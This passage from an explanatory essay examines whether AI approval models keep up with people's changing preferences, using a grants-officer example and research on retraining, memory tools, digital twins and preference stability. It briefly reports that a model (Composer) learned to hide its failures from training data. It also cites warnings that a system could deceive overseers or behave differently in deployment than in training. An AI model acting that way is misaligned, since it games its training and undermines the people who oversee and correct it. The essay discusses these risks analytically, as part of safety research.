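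Christiano gives two reasons for keeping the probability above zero. First, a person who steps in once a century may forget what the job is. He considers this a weak constraint, since one person can oversee thousands of machines and still review a few decisions a day. Second, human decisions provide training data, and a weak system may predict people well only if it consults them regularly. A capable system can infer a lot from indirect evidence. For example, if it hears someone ask for care with some boxes, it can expect that person to object to a plan to drop them.

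Consultations are rare and nobody has to wait for them, so the person can spend hours on each one. Christiano thinks the system's prediction of such a considered verdict could be better than the actual verdict of someone in a hurry. Even a fairly weak predictor might do better when decisions are quick or emotionally charged. He suggests testing this by recording the context of some decisions, letting people deliberate about them at length, and seeing whether the AI or a person judging on the spot comes closer to the conclusions they reach.

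For the officer, this would mean predicting what she would decide after a week with the drafts, when she might have noticed that her track-record criterion shuts out new groups. A correct prediction would capture the change she made on reflection in June without the hour of reading that led to it, but nobody would notice a wrong one until the coin next came up heads. In his grant proposal to the Future of Life Institute, Christiano named harm from wrong predictions as a central safety problem for the approach.

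Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents the same idea as a form of retraining. The developer continually labels a random sample of live cases and trains on them, instead of collecting a dataset once. If the system cannot tell in advance which cases a person will label, the sampled cases cannot differ systematically from the rest. The training data then change as the live decisions change, unlike the officer's January comparisons.

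### Three limits

Retraining usually pools many people's judgments, so the model can miss a change in one person's judgments. Suppose two hundred foundations share an approval model and each supplies the same amount of data. If only this officer's weight for small organisations rises from 1 to 3, the pooled weight rises from 1 to about 1.01, and the model will barely change however often the developer retrains it. OpenAI made a related point after the GPT-4o withdrawal, saying that a single default could not capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, calls one averaged preference model inadequate where values differ between cultures.

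The developer could fit a separate model for each officer, or adjust the pooled model for each one. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. But splitting the data makes each model noisier, just as a lower γ does. If someone has few recorded choices, a model that averages over people who resemble her may serve her better than a model of her own.

Retraining also comes too late for a sudden change, such as news that arrives on the morning of the decision or a criterion that the officer drops while reading the drafts. Retraining more often reduces the expected loss but doesn't eliminate it, and it doesn't help if she has supplied no new judgments since the last round.

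The third limit is that the fresh judgments come from live choice. Programmers using Tab accept or reject each suggestion as it appears, their decision takes effect, and Cursor trains on the record. Jain explains that after each update the old data no longer match the model being trained, so Cursor has to collect new data by showing the updated model to real users. If Tab applied its edits without asking, Cursor would lose most of the signal that keeps Tab up to date. Composer already faces a mild version of this problem. Jackson and colleagues expect that as its tasks get longer, users will return only every few hours and give rarer but clearer feedback. The fastest retraining on record therefore shows how much a system can learn from live choice, but gives little evidence of how a system would keep up without it.

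### When a small sample is enough

Christiano's scheme suggests a reply to the third limit. Somebody has to keep choosing, but perhaps only in a small random sample of cases, while the system handles the rest. Whether that sample is enough depends on how the developer picks the cases and on what has changed.

The selection has to be random, and the system must not be able to influence it. Thumbs-up ratings are not a random sample, because users decide when to click. Cursor had a subtler problem because it originally discarded any example in which its model, Composer, made an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader. Training then taught Composer to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept its failures out of the data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

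The change also has to affect enough decisions to show up in the sample. If half of a million decisions go against what people want, ten random consultations will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only one in a thousand does, there are still a thousand bad decisions, but the chance of finding one in ten consultations is about 1 per cent. A sample can reveal a broad shift towards small organisations long before it reveals a new objection to one rare type of grant. One surprising answer could also be choice noise, so the developer needs several before changing much.

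Finally, people have to be able to live with the mistakes the system makes between consultations. Programmers can undo a poor edit in a second, but a shelter that has closed for lack of money may not reopen when the next update reveals the mistake.

Sampling therefore suits decisions that are many, small, similar and reversible. The officer makes only a few decisions, which are large and hard to reverse. At four decisions a year, a 0.001 per cent chance of consultation on each would mean one consultation every 25,000 years on average, and even a 10 per cent chance would mean one every two and a half years. Retraining would require her to compare about twenty pairs of drafts before each search. If that takes as long as reading a short list of five, the foundation saves none of her time, though it does get a better list.

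## The case for updating the model in context or predicting the person

Retraining needs about twenty comparisons from the grants officer before each search, because a handful of choices can't shift an approval model's weights reliably. If the approval model is built on a language model, the developer can instead add a sentence or a document to its input, which changes the scores at once without changing the weights. Like retraining, this happens before the search, so the generator can find draft C.

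The officer can supply the new information herself by stating what has changed, which takes her a minute or so. If she doesn't, the system can try to infer the change from events she has mentioned for other reasons. A more ambitious system would predict what she would decide if she read the drafts today, and act on that prediction. Inference and prediction take none of her time, but they require much more of the system.

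### Stating the change

Suppose that in June she writes, "Small organisations now matter more to me than track record." The two-feature model r doesn't take text as input, so a developer or a language model has to translate her sentence into numerical weights. Any weights that fit her sentence rank draft C first, B second and A third. Going from A to B loses 0.3 of track record and gains 0.5 in the share for small organisations, so B scores higher whenever the weight on small organisations is more than 0.6 times the weight on track record. Going from B to C loses 0.3 and gains 0.3, so C scores higher whenever small organisations have the larger weight.

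A vaguer sentence, such as "I care more about small organisations than I did in January", would be less informative. It could mean that their weight rose from 1 to 1.5 while track record stayed at 3, in which case draft A would still lead B by 3.0 to 2.85. The system could ask her whether small organisations or track record now matters more to her.

### Inferring the change from events

Often she won't write any such sentence. But in March, while asking an assistant for help with a letter, she may mention that she has joined the board of a village food bank. A perceptive colleague might guess from this that she will now give small organisations more weight.

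Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, tested whether language models can make this kind of guess. Real conversations don't record when or why a preference changed, so the researchers used simulated users. Their program first set each user's preferences and the life events that changed them, and language models then wrote six months of conversations to match. Each event comes up in a short conversation that doesn't state the new preference.

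One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she asks for comfort and responds well to stories and imagery. By December, a fire at the restaurant and other events have led her to prefer a step-by-step plan. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model under test has to pick the best of five replies. All five suit the occasion, but one tells a story, as she would have liked in September, and another gives her three steps for the next day.

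The version of 19 November 2026 has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. The average history is about 4,300 turns, roughly the length of a 400-page book. When a user's preference has changed, the old preference is one of the wrong answers.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8 per cent correct. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated one 29.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong answers.

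Li and colleagues tested whether the models were losing track of the evidence in such long histories. They gave two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions with only the relevant conversations, which were about 3 per cent of the usual length. Astra scored 27.0 per cent and Argon 58.0 per cent, no better than their 28.5 and 63.5 per cent with the full histories. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user states the new preference, Astra's score rose by 22 points and Argon's by 11. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked nearly as well, so the models were doing more than matching words in the sentence to words in the answers.

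### How far to trust the benchmark

The questions are harder than those in ordinary use. Li and colleagues showed each candidate question to five models without the history and dropped it if any model answered correctly, which left fewer than one in ten. This removes questions where the right answer is what most people would want, so a model can score below chance. With a looser filter, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. A score of 52.8 per cent therefore doesn't mean that an assistant would misjudge its user half the time. But the filter applied to changed and unchanged preferences alike, so it doesn't easily explain why every model did worse on the changed ones.

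It is less certain that the tested models favour the outdated preference, because the evidence comes mostly from one part of the benchmark. Three language models wrote the conversations. The outdated preference accounted for 38.2 per cent of errors on changed preferences in conversations written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7 per cent in those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6 per cent in those by Gemini 3 Flash, about the rate expected by chance. The gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences was similar across all three sets, but small, at 2.7 points overall. The gain from one added sentence is better evidence that the tested models failed to work out the new preference.

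The changes are also synthetic, since a language model invented each event and its effect on the user. In the test, 59 per cent of the questions concern a preference that changed, but real events usually change preferences less. In a survey that Li and colleagues ran to calibrate their program, fewer than a fifth of events greatly changed several related preferences. The officer may join the food bank's board and still care most about track record, so keeping the old preference until she says otherwise may be a sensible default. But the 25 models didn't follow that default consistently. They averaged only 27.9 per cent on questions where nothing had changed, and a model that always kept the old preference should do well on those.

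Li and colleagues tested whether the events implied the new preferences by showing three annotators 60 questions, each with the old preference, the user's remarks about the event and five possible preferences. The majority picked the intended one on 86.7 per cent of the questions. The annotators had an easier task than the models, since they knew which preference to consider and didn't have to find the event in a long history. Their agreement also shows only that people's expectations of how such an event would change someone match what the language model generated. A real restaurant owner might like stories just as much after a fire as before.

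Given the full history, Argon scored 76.2 per cent and Astra 33.3 per cent on the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed. So some current models can make many of these inferences, but a foundation couldn't assume that its own model could.

### Acting on outdated facts

A system also has to infer when a person's circumstances have changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. In one, a user says he enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. He may like cycling as much as before, but he can't do it for now.

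For each scenario, Chao and colleagues used three kinds of question: a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a question that assumes it does, and a question that mentions neither fact but whose good answer depends on the new one. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for scenarios where both remarks concern the same thing, such as a home in Seattle and a new lease in Portland. The second is for scenarios where a change in one thing affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute.

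| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% / 69% | 35% / 9% | 91% / 89% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% / 14% | 2% / 2% | 78% / 75% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% / 55% | 29% / 17% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the nine ordinary language models, at 55.2 per cent overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 per cent. CUPMEM is a memory system that Chao and colleagues built themselves. The language models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

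The second row describes the most worrying case for the foundation. Suppose that in June the officer reuses her January request for a budget that tops up the youth shelter "as before". A model might correctly answer that the shelter has lost its other funder if she asked directly, but it could still draft the top-up because her request assumes that a top-up is enough. If she hasn't heard the news, she will have no reason to change that assumption in her instructions.

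### Search and memory tools

When a history is too long or too expensive to include in full, developers often add a search tool that picks out relevant passages, or a memory tool that stores facts about the user. Li and colleagues tested both on the changed preferences. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 52.1 per cent with the full history to 42.2 per cent with a standard keyword search, and was slightly lower still with a search based on similarity of meaning. Mem0, a widely used memory tool, barely changed GPT-4.1's score, which went from 19.3 to 19.9 per cent.

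The search tools look for text that resembles the question, and a remark about a career change or a diagnosis rarely resembles a question about how someone likes to receive advice. The keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5 per cent of questions, fewer than the 22.1 per cent expected from a random draw. In the officer's case, a request for a grants budget resembles her old messages about grants budgets more than her remark about the food bank, which came up in a conversation about a letter.

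Finding the right passage isn't enough either. Li and colleagues gave Astra and Argon only the relevant conversations and had them write notes on any changed preferences, then answer from those notes. They scored 21.5 and 42.0 per cent, less than when they read the conversations directly. Chao and colleagues found a similar problem in LightMem, the best of the existing memory tools they tested. For direct questions, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5 per cent of the time, but more than half of its answers in those cases were still wrong. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the old memories it affected, but classified only 3.3 per cent of them as needing an update.

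CUPMEM makes that judgement a separate step. When new information arrives, it searches for older memories that the information could affect, even indirectly, and decides whether to keep, replace or retire each one. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. However, Chao and colleagues tested their prototype on their own benchmark, and it did worst on questions that mention neither fact, which are the closest to ordinary requests.

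Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, measured how much each past message raised a model's probability of giving the right answer, and trained a retrieval system to pick the messages that raised it most. The system averaged 84.9 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 65.6 for the best existing tool and 64.1 for the full history. Some of this gain may come from training on questions from the same benchmarks. According to Li and colleagues, none of these benchmarks includes the outdated preference among the answers.

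Other designs have gained less. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a log of every memory update, with the reason for it, to agents working with changing software, workflows and user preferences. The agents averaged 39.6 per cent, and the log added 1.5 points. So the tools developers commonly add to assistants don't recover missed changes, but purpose-built ones may recover a good share of them.

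### Predicting the verdict

Charlie Steiner's objection to the Rater Assist team, the Google DeepMind researchers who expect people to keep giving input as their values evolve, goes further than any of these tools. When the team described people reviewing an AI's draft constitution, Steiner replied that a committee reviewing a proposal is a physical system and so can be predicted. Before an important decision, an AI good at such predictions could work out what the committee would say about this proposal at this time and treat that as the committee's feedback, which would make the meeting unnecessary if the prediction were accurate.

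This answers the worry about staleness, because the system predicts the committee as it is now, and an accurate prediction includes any change of mind since January. Steiner also warned against arguments for human involvement that assume AI will remain ignorant of how people behave, since it will eventually be smart enough to predict them in new situations. He thought a real committee gives an AI more opportunity to manipulate its overseers than a prediction inside the AI's own decision process does.

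Sophie Bridgers, replying for the team, asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. Checking them requires some human input, and the team expected to reduce that input, not end it, even after a system had passed the check. The team was also reluctant to assume that the AI knows best and to ignore people who disagree with it. Finally, the team warned that even a system that predicts human values perfectly could learn to deceive people or sabotage their work, for example by behaving differently in deployment than in training.

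A system that can predict what the committee would say may still not act on the prediction, so accurate predictions alone wouldn't make the meeting unnecessary. In the officer's case, showing that the predictions are accurate would also take a lot of evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system gets fewer than one in twenty of her verdicts wrong, a developer would need 59 correct predictions in a row. At four decisions a year, that would take almost fifteen years. Twenty comparisons a month would supply enough in three months, but she would then be doing all the work that retraining would require of her. Choice noise makes the test harder, because even a perfect model of her preferences would often predict her choice wrongly when she values two drafts almost equally.

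A system that passes the test in March may also fail in June. If her preferences were stable during the test, passing shows that the system can predict a stable person, but is only weak evidence that it would detect a change. With a human in the counterfactual loop, random consultations would continue the test, but they would be too rare at a foundation that makes four decisions a year.

Steiner's argument also works only if the system has evidence about the committee's present state. Weather forecasters understand the atmosphere well but still need this morning's measurements. If the officer has come to care more about small organisations but has told nobody and made no decisions since, even a very intelligent system may have no evidence of the change.

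Reflective revision is a better case for prediction. She drops the track-record criterion because all five drafts treat new groups badly. The system wrote those drafts, so with a good enough simulation of her reading them, it could predict that she would notice this flaw and drop the criterion.

Using a predicted committee to choose among many proposals carries a further risk. As with the approval model r, the search will tend to find drafts that the prediction overrates. A real committee would reject some of these, but if the system acts on its prediction, nobody reads them before the money goes out.

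### How well digital twins predict people

The closest thing today to Steiner's predictor is a digital twin, a language model that receives detailed information about a specific person and answers as that person would. Researchers usually judge twins against retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer when asked a question again.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, summarise the best-known results. Park and colleagues built digital twins from interviews and surveys of 1,052 people. The twins predicted participants' answers to a large American social survey 86 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers. Another project, Twin-2K-500, used more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people. Its twins were right 71.7 per cent of the time, about 88 per cent of the participants' own retest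 accuracy, which implies that participants repeated their answers about 82 per cent of the time.

A good predictor can match a person's choices more often than the person repeats them. Suppose the officer picks B over A 71 per cent of the time, as under her new weights, and each pick is independent. Two of her picks will then match only 59 per cent of the time, while a system that always predicts B will be right 71 per cent of the time. So a twin that reaches 88 per cent of retest consistency may be further from the best possible prediction than it seems.

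Retest consistency also doesn't isolate the answers that have changed. If nine in ten of a person's answers have stayed the same, a twin that misses every change can still get 90 per cent right.

Wang and colleagues then asked whether twins capture what sets one person apart from another. They took 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each with two groups of participants, and subtracted the group's average from every answer, leaving how far each person differed from others in the same situation. In a framing experiment, which compares responses to the same choice described as a gain or as a loss, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but their correlation with individual differences was 0.003. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest, 0.26, would at best make a study as precise as one with 7 per cent more human participants.

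A twin of the officer might therefore predict how grants officers choose in general but reveal little about how this one differs from the rest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to twins, because many of the experiments had no obvious connection to the information the twins were given. A record of her past grant decisions would be much more closely related to the June decision than a personality survey is to a framing experiment. But Wang and colleagues also included a study of political attitudes, where party membership bears directly on the answers. Newer models and richer information improved some of the results but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed.

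Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern with other models. The twins' accuracy on 17 tasks was between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent, but correlations with individual people's answers to particular questions were mostly below 0.30. The twins also tended to be more rational than the people they represented. In one task, every model chose the option that maximised the chance of being right, while only 30 per cent of the people did. Someone who wants to predict the officer's verdict after long reflection may welcome this greater rationality, but it makes the twin a worse guide to what she would pick today.

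Zhang and Ma's most relevant test for staleness used surveys that the same people had answered repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the twins the date, the state of the pandemic or the main events of the time. For three of the models, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point whichever they supplied. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but the information barely improved their predictions. There was little to gain from it if few of the answers depended on the date. Still, these twins didn't turn information about the present into better predictions of the person, which Steiner's predictor has to do.

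### What a stated change requires

Of the three routes, telling the model that a preference has changed has the best evidence. In the HorizonBench tests, one sentence stating the change improved Astra's and Argon's accuracy more than any search or memory tool did, but only to 49 and 69 per cent respectively. Part of the remaining error may come from the replies themselves, since both models could identify the preference behind a reply only about 82 per cent of the time when they read the reply on its own.

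The old evidence can also interfere with the new. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models a corrected fact and three unrelated ones, with an instruction that later statements replace earlier ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated fact with the outdated version of the corrected one, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for the larger Qwen3-14B. The corrections were invented and often contradicted common knowledge, for example by naming the wrong author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which probably made the models more likely to answer with the old versions. A larger model reading about someone's preferences may do better. But the developer should still mark the officer's January statements as superseded rather than just put her June sentence next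 to them. The developer should not delete them, since Xu and colleagues point out that an old rule may still apply in some settings.

A stated change is live human input, because it comes from the officer at about the time of the decision and contains information the system didn't have. So its success supports the Rater Assist team's claim that people need to keep supplying information about their values. It gives much less support to live choice, because the officer can supply the information without reading five drafts, and the generator receives it before the search. If nothing else changes, one sentence in June can also serve the September decision, whereas live choice would have her read a new list each time.

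But she can state a change only if she has noticed it. A funder's withdrawal is easy to notice once the letter arrives, but she might never notice her weights shifting from 3 and 1 to 2 and 3 over five months. If someone asked her in June whether her priorities had changed, she could honestly say no and then pick B over A. That pick would be evidence of the shift she hadn't noticed, although a single pick is weak evidence.

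In some of these cases, the system can help by showing her two short summaries, one with a stronger track record and one with more money for small organisations, and asking which she prefers instead of whether anything has changed. This is a small live comparison that takes far less time than reading five full drafts. It works only for trade-offs that the developer thought to include. The developer had not included unfairness to new groups, and she noticed it only because she had whole drafts in front of her. Once she has noticed it, she can describe it in a sentence, and the generator can search again before any money goes out.

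## How often preferences change between training and decision

The example assumes that the grants officer's weights changed between January and June. Real people's preferences may change less, or less often. The first premise in the case for live choice is that a relevant change has occurred since the last update. If such changes are rare, the officer's reading in June will usually confirm what the model would have picked. Their frequency is hard to measure because people give different answers to the same question even when nothing about them has changed.

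### Separating change from noise

In an invented example, many grants officers at a foundation each compare the same pairs of draft budgets twice. Their answers agree 85 per cent of the time when the two sittings are a day apart, and 75 per cent of the time when they are six months apart. Only the ten-point difference may reflect real change in the officers' preferences over six months, because 15 per cent of the answers differed after a single day.

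Choice noise can hide changes in preference, because an officer whose ranking of a pair has reversed will sometimes repeat her old answer by chance. The ten-point drop in agreement can therefore reflect a change in more than one preference in ten. If the noise is equally strong at every sitting and a share c of the rankings has reversed, agreement after six months is 0.85(1 − c) + 0.15c. This comes to 75 per cent when c is about 0.14, or one ranking in seven. But if the officers remembered their answers from the day before and repeated them, the noise is greater than 15 per cent and less of the drop is real change.

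Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this kind of noise in a serious decision by asking people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, 82 people saw the same six pairs twice per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The order of the patients and of their features varied to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

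Participants made their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time on three pairs that nearly everyone judged alike, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three pairs that divided people. Because this measure compares each answer with the person's most common one, it makes people look more consistent than a simple retest would. Given how much the participants varied, two answers by the same person to a divisive pair would agree only about four times in five. Misclicks explain little of the inconsistency, since participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

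Noise is greatest when the options are close, so a developer looking for change should use pairs that were once clear-cut. Drafts A and B are a poor test of the officer, because the change in her weights raises her chance of picking B only from 40 to 71 per cent. A better test pairs a draft that scores 1.0 for track record and 0 for small organisations with one that scores 0.2 and 1.0. Her chance of picking the second rises from 20 to 80 per cent, so the developer learns much more from a single answer.

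A later study by several of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?*, found signs of real drift as well as noise. It followed 404 people through three to five sessions of kidney choices, again within two weeks. They changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's sixty answers in each session and checked how often the same person's models from different sessions agreed about new pairs. Agreement fell as the time between the sessions grew. Equally strong noise in every session would lower agreement by the same amount whatever the interval, so something about how these people decided was changing.

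Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, but their values may not have changed. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or found a shortcut after a couple of hundred comparisons. We can't tell which from their choices alone, and only the first is a reason to update an approval model.

Developers can rarely run even this check on the data they already have. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, public datasets of preference judgments often include the time of each judgment but don't reliably identify the person who made it, so a shift in judgments between January and June could mean either that people changed their minds or that different people were answering.

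### Everyday preferences over 13 weeks

For HorizonBench, a test of whether language models notice changed preferences, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to find out how often preferences change after an event. They collected 83,024 ratings on a seven-point scale. Most of the ratings concerned 52 everyday preferences, such as those for spicy food and competitive environments.

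At each survey, participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six again. Li and colleagues had all six ratings from both surveys for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This was true of 17.5 per cent of the events (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9).

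The choice of three points matters a great deal, as the results for other thresholds show.

| Minimum movement | Share of events | Average number of ratings that moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.9 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.6 |

A one-point movement on a seven-point scale may only reflect a different mood, so the first row probably contains a lot of noise. The 17.5 per cent also contains noise, which Li and colleagues don't subtract. Suppose that no preference changed, but each rating had a 13 per cent chance of landing three or more points away two weeks later. If the six ratings moved independently, two or more would move that far after 17.8 per cent of events, which is about what the survey found. If the chance were 5 per cent, this would happen after only 3.3 per cent of events.

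In the events that met the three-point threshold, an average of 2.6 ratings moved, compared with the 2.2 expected from independent noise at the 13 per cent level. This counts against pure noise because it suggests that preferences linked to the same event moved together, as they would if the event had caused the changes. But a participant who rushed through one survey would produce the same pattern.

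The released data could help show whether the events caused the preference changes. Some planned events did not happen or happened late, and participants still rated the six linked preferences again. If those ratings changed as often as the ratings linked to events that happened on time, the events had little to do with the changes. Li and colleagues leave the missed and late events out of their estimate.

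The sample is also unusual. All but one of the participants were aged 18 to 39, and 86.9 per cent reported working in data annotation or AI training. People who rate things for a living may be more consistent than others, or quicker and less careful. Participants also chose the events themselves and picked preferences they thought those events might affect, so the result probably overstates how often preferences ordinarily change in a fortnight.

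A developer also cannot estimate change over a longer period by compounding the fortnightly rate. With a 17.5 per cent chance each fortnight, the officer would have an 85 per cent chance of at least one such change in twenty weeks. But that calculation counts the noise ten times, and a preference that changes in March may change back in April.

Finally, these are ratings, but an approval model needs only rankings. If a holiday makes someone rate all six preferences two points higher, their order stays the same, and a model fitted to comparisons remains just as accurate.

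### Care near the end of life

When a patient can no longer speak, doctors sometimes have to act on preferences the patient expressed months earlier. Whatever authority those preferences should have, it matters how often they would still be accurate.

In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (2020), Etkind, Lovell and colleagues followed frail older people in south London for 24 weeks after an acute illness. The median age was 84. At the start, 82 people rated the importance of six aims of care from 0 to 4, and the researchers asked again after 12 and 24 weeks. They called a rating stable if it never varied by more than one point.

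By that standard, 61 per cent of people were stable on extending life, compared with between 80 and 86 per cent on each of the other five aims (quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting people close to them and staying out of hospital). Extending life became more important to 14 people and less important to 13, so an approval model that pooled all these patients would have shown little change, even though about two in five had moved by more than a point.

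The participants also named their most important aim, and these answers looked far less stable. Of those who answered at least twice, 82 per cent changed their top aim at some point. The top aim changed between one survey and the next 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 83 per cent expected if people had picked at random from the six aims.

The two results are compatible because most participants rated several aims as very important. A person who gives both comfort and independence a 4 can change which one they rank first without valuing either more or less than before. An outdated ranking of two near-equal aims in an approval model therefore often does little harm. It can still do harm if the options force a hard choice between them, for example if one treatment offers more comfort and another more independence.

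Etkind and colleagues did not retest people after a day or two, so nobody knows how much of the instability was noise. They counted a change of one point as stable, which removes some of the noise but also hides real changes. A move from 2 to 3, for example, takes an aim from unimportant to important by their own definition. The results also leave out people who died or withdrew before a second survey, and their preferences may have changed the most.

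A group's preferences can look stable even when its members' preferences do not. In *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* (Meghani, Chittams and colleagues, 2013), 241 patients chose between pairs of treatments that differed in pain relief, side-effects, cost and type of drug. About 200 of them repeated the exercise three months later. The group ranked these factors in the same order of importance both times, with pain relief first and cost last. But individual patients' rankings agreed only modestly between the two sessions, with a kappa of 0.28 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

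That figure is low, but Meghani and colleagues estimated each patient's weights from only twelve choices at each visit. Weights based on so few choices would differ between visits even if the patient's preferences hadn't changed.

Research on the subject is fairly extensive but uneven. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found 52 articles reporting on 40 studies. More than half of the preferences measured concerned particular treatments, and few participants were over 80. The review reports that wishes about life-sustaining treatment and place of death changed for "a significant minority". It maps the research without combining the results into one rate of stability. Such a rate would be hard to interpret because it depends on the interval, the question and how large a movement counts as a change, as the table of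 thresholds above illustrates.

### Whether people see their own changes coming

If the officer could predict how her preferences would change, the foundation wouldn't need to guess how long its model would stay accurate. In January, she could tell the developer which of her answers would hold until June and which to ask about again.

The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, whom Li and colleagues cite, coined the term projection bias for people's tendency to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones. This gives a reason to doubt that an officer could schedule enough updates, since one with this bias would schedule too few in good faith. Some of the research cited in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) concerns temporary states such as craving, which affects how much someone values an opioid. Failing to imagine oneself without a craving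 is different from failing to foresee new values, so the size of the bias in one case is weak evidence of its size in the other.

The end-of-history illusion is closer to the officer's case. It is a pattern in which people of all ages recall having changed a lot but expect to change little from now on. They may underestimate how much they will change, or they may exaggerate how much they have already changed. To tell which, researchers have to record people's predictions and then follow the same people until the date the predictions cover.

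Li and colleagues surveyed participants repeatedly over a short period, asking them each time to predict how they would rate the 52 preferences in later surveys. The released data include these predictions. Li and colleagues point out that projection bias would make the predicted ratings flatter over time than the actual ones. But noise would have the same effect. A person who correctly expects to stay at 5 may give ratings of 5, 4, 6 and 5, which vary more than her prediction. A fair test would have to check whether ratings moved in a consistent direction that people failed to predict, or compare the movement with a retest after a day or two.

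Etkind and colleagues interviewed 17 of their patients. Some expected their preferences to stay the same, but their questionnaire answers changed. Others expected their preferences to change, but they didn't.

People are better at predicting how they will react to something specific. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from the film website MovieLens, which asked members how they would rate films they said they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. Members' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for systems that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the member's prediction to all the information the systems used reduced the squared error by 26 per cent. The member's earlier predictions about other films did not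 provide the same improvement.

This supports asking people about the options in front of them. It doesn't show that they foresee changes in taste, because they were using their existing tastes to predict their reaction to a new film. The 551 cases are also a small and selected part of the data, because members ignored 98.8 per cent of the prompts and later rated few of the films they had made predictions about.

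One result suggests that taste in films changes slowly. Members sometimes said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated years earlier. Their predictions for these films had a correlation of 0.67 with their old ratings, almost the same as for ratings they gave later. If their tastes had changed much, the correlation should have been lower, though some members may have dimly remembered the film, which would raise the correlation. Many people had rated these older films, and the trained systems predicted the ratings as well as the members did, or better. A model with plenty of data can therefore stay accurate for a long time where tastes hold steady.

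### Variation between settings

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger figure for instability, based on a dataset called Chameleon. The dataset covers three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each post from a different community. A language model filled in psychological questionnaires as if it had written the post, which gave each post 26 scores covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. About 74 per cent of the variation in these scores was between posts by the same person, and 26 per cent was between people.

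If the 74 per cent reflected real differences in what people value from one setting to the next, a model of a person's stable preferences would miss most of what mattered. But the calculation divides the variation into two parts when it has three sources:

stable share = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

The trait is what stays the same about a person, the state is how the person differs in a particular setting, and the error is the mistake in scoring a post. Subtracting the stable share of 26 per cent from 100 leaves 74 per cent, which combines state and error. States matter more than twice as much as traits if error accounts for 10 of those 74 points, but about half as much if it accounts for 60. In a follow-up, *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) themselves describe the result as obtained "without removing measurement noise".

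Harry and colleagues argued that noise couldn't explain the figure, because the stable share was almost the same on all 26 scores and two different ways of extracting features from the posts gave 74 and 72 per cent. But the same language model filled in the questionnaires each time, and could have made errors of similar size throughout. When the two methods scored the same post on the same scale, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.06. The researchers attribute this to differences in calibration. Correlation isn't affected when one method scores consistently higher than the other or spreads its scores more widely, so calibration could explain the low correlation only if the differences were more complicated than these.

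They also found that the two methods agreed well on the overall pattern of a post's 26 scores, with a correlation of 0.71. This would be more reassuring if the pattern varied a lot between posts. If both methods give nearly every post the same typical pattern, they will agree even when the scores contain little information about each post's writer.

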